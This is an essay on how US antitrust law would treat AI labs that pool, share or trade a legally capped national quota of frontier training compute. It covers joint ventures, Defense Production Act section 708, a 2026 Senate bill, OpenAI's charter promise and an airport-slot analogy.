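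Safety is a weak defense under current law. An engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public from dangerous construction, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept an argument that competition itself was harmful. One of the Chamber's experts cited this case to question whether agencies could weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all.

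### Agreeing to share or limit quota

Labs could instead stay separate and make an agreement about quota. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, so the companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

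If a law gave each of five labs a fifth of the quota and they privately agreed to use only half of it, that would look like a plain agreement to restrict output, which is usually illegal in itself. An agreement to leave coding models to one lab and scientific models to another would be just as risky, because it divides the market. Staying within the limit set by law does not by itself involve an agreement with rivals.

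A joint venture that uses the labs' combined compute to train one large model has a better chance, since it might create a product that none of them could make alone. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and ask how much competition remained. Under guidelines from 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC generally wouldn't challenge a research venture for reducing innovation if at least three independent, comparable research efforts remained outside it. With five labs, the guidelines would have protected a venture between two of them, but not one among three. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in late 2024 and have been working on a replacement.

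### When the government decides

Congress could avoid most of these problems by assigning the quota itself. Federal agencies aren't liable under the Sherman Act, and courts generally won't punish a company for doing what another federal law clearly requires. If Congress gave the whole quota to one project, the other labs would have no antitrust claim against the allocation, though they might have a constitutional one.

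Informal encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies from antitrust law. In the 1930s, big oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such approval gave them no immunity. By the same reasoning, labs that merged or limited their training because the White House had asked them to would be taking a serious risk. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for obeying an order under it, but not for going along with an informal request.

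Even with a legal monopoly on frontier training, a private project wouldn't be exempt from antitrust law in everything it did. For instance, if it refused to sell to a customer who also bought from a foreign competitor, a court might well apply antitrust law to the refusal. Congress would have to decide how far the exemption reached.

### Three possible protections

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, is the mildest of the available protections. It requires courts to judge a joint research or production venture by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, they can limit their liability for the conduct they disclosed to actual damages instead of triple. If a court found that a venture had cost ten million subscribers $24 each, for example, the companies would owe $240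 million instead of $720 million.

The Act doesn't cover most restrictions on the partners' other research, except those needed to protect the venture's secrets. A national project whose members had to stop their own frontier work would probably fall outside it. The Act is much better suited to labs that remain separate and share experiments to avoid duplicating them. Just Security says the notification process generally won't help fast-moving security work, because researchers may have no formal contract. That is less of a problem for a planned program of shared experiments.

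Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, giving companies a complete defense to antitrust claims over actions they take under an approved "voluntary agreement". The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. A federal official then sponsors the agreement and chairs its meetings, which are transcribed in full. The attorney general must also find, after consulting the FTC, that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The agreement lasts up to five years and is renewable. A company that relies on the defense must prove that it followed the rules.

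Unlike most of the Act, section 708 has no expiration date. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the coronavirus pandemic. A president who thought uncontrolled AI endangered the country could try to use it for a shared training program or an agreed limit on compute. But the finding about alternatives would be hard to make if separate, regulated labs could achieve the same purpose. Participation is also voluntary, so a lab could refuse to join.

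The third possibility is a new law. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. The companies would first have to give the Justice Department written notice describing the danger and the proposed limit. The companies' only purpose would have to be reducing certain security risks, which include theft by China, help with building weapons, and loss of human control. If anyone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for that purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

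*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year.

The Schiff-Banks bill doesn't mention mergers, and its exemption for limiting AI wouldn't obviously cover pooling. If four labs stopped training so that a fifth could use their quota for a much bigger run, they would be concentrating development as well as limiting it, and they would probably have commercial reasons for the deal too. Another part of the bill fits better, because it would let companies give one another "assistance" against the listed risks, which it defines to include hardware and staff. Separate labs could therefore lend chips to a shared safety program, as long as the program didn't use them to improve commercial models.

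A country that wanted one project would need a law that named the project, exempted the transfer of staff, chips and model weights from antitrust law, and set an end date. Without an end date, the exemption could outlast the agreement that justified it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that competition late in AGI development could leave too little time for safety. It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

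If every lab made this promise and kept it, the country could end up with a single project without nationalizing any lab. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. Its investors would have strong reasons to object, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce the promise. The rival would also have to agree. Reuters reported that OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and that Amodei declined.

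Antitrust law treats the two halves of the promise differently. OpenAI may stop training frontier models if it decides alone, but an agreement with the leading lab to stop would be an agreement between competitors not to compete. If OpenAI also handed that lab its quota, the transfer could count as a sale of assets under the Clayton Act. Among five equal labs, it would leave one with 40% of the quota and raise the index to 2,800, as a merger would.

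A quota law should specify in advance what happens to a lab's share of compute when the lab stops. If the share goes back to the allocator, OpenAI could keep its promise by lending researchers and publishing its methods, and officials could decide whether the leading lab should also get the compute.

### Competition among labs that share a quota

Splitting the quota avoids a merger, but the surviving labs may still compete weakly. Because compute is fixed, none of them can greatly expand its service to take customers from the others, so they could all charge high prices without any agreement. Published compute accounts would help regulators but might also help the labs monitor one another and avoid competing hard.

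In an ordinary market, high prices attract new companies. Companies that want to merge can defend the merger by showing that newcomers would arrive soon enough, and on a large enough scale, to restore competition. A full quota keeps newcomers out, so this defense would nearly always fail. A quota would therefore make pooling more attractive to the labs but also strengthen the legal case against letting them merge.

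The allocator could reserve some compute for newcomers. If it gave five new labs 1% each and left the existing labs with 19% each, the index would fall only from 2,000 to 1,810, which is still highly concentrated. But the new labs would have a chance to prove themselves, as Motif did in South Korea.

Tradable quota would let a promising newcomer buy compute, but it would also let the richest lab buy everyone else's. Suppose one of five equal labs buys two percentage points of the national quota from each of the other four every year. The first year's purchases raise the index by 80 points, too little to trigger the presumption of harm. After five years that lab has 60% of the quota and the index is 4,000. If the agencies were watching and willing to sue, they could step in earlier, because the guidelines let them consider a series of purchases together and the lab would pass 30% in the second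 year.

The United States has run a market like this at its busiest airports. The government limited takeoffs and landings at a few of them in the late 1960s, and in 1986 it began letting airlines buy and sell most of the slots, which are rights to take off or land at a set time. Established airlines came to hold most of the slots, and newcomers struggled to get any. When American Airlines and US Airways tried to merge in 2013, the Justice Department objected partly because the new company would have had 69% of the slots at Reagan National Airport in Washington. In the settlement, the airlines gave up 104 slots there and 34 at LaGuardia in New York to low-cost carriers.

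Regulators were able to repair some of the damage because a slot is just as useful to a new owner. Compute quota would be too, but a lab that had stopped frontier training for several years might no longer have the researchers to use it. Limiting holdings from the start would be safer, for example by forbidding any lab to hold more than 30% of the national quota. The country would then have at least four quota holders if it used its full allowance. The limit would have to count labs under common ownership or control as one holder, or an investor could assemble a single project out of nominally separate companies.
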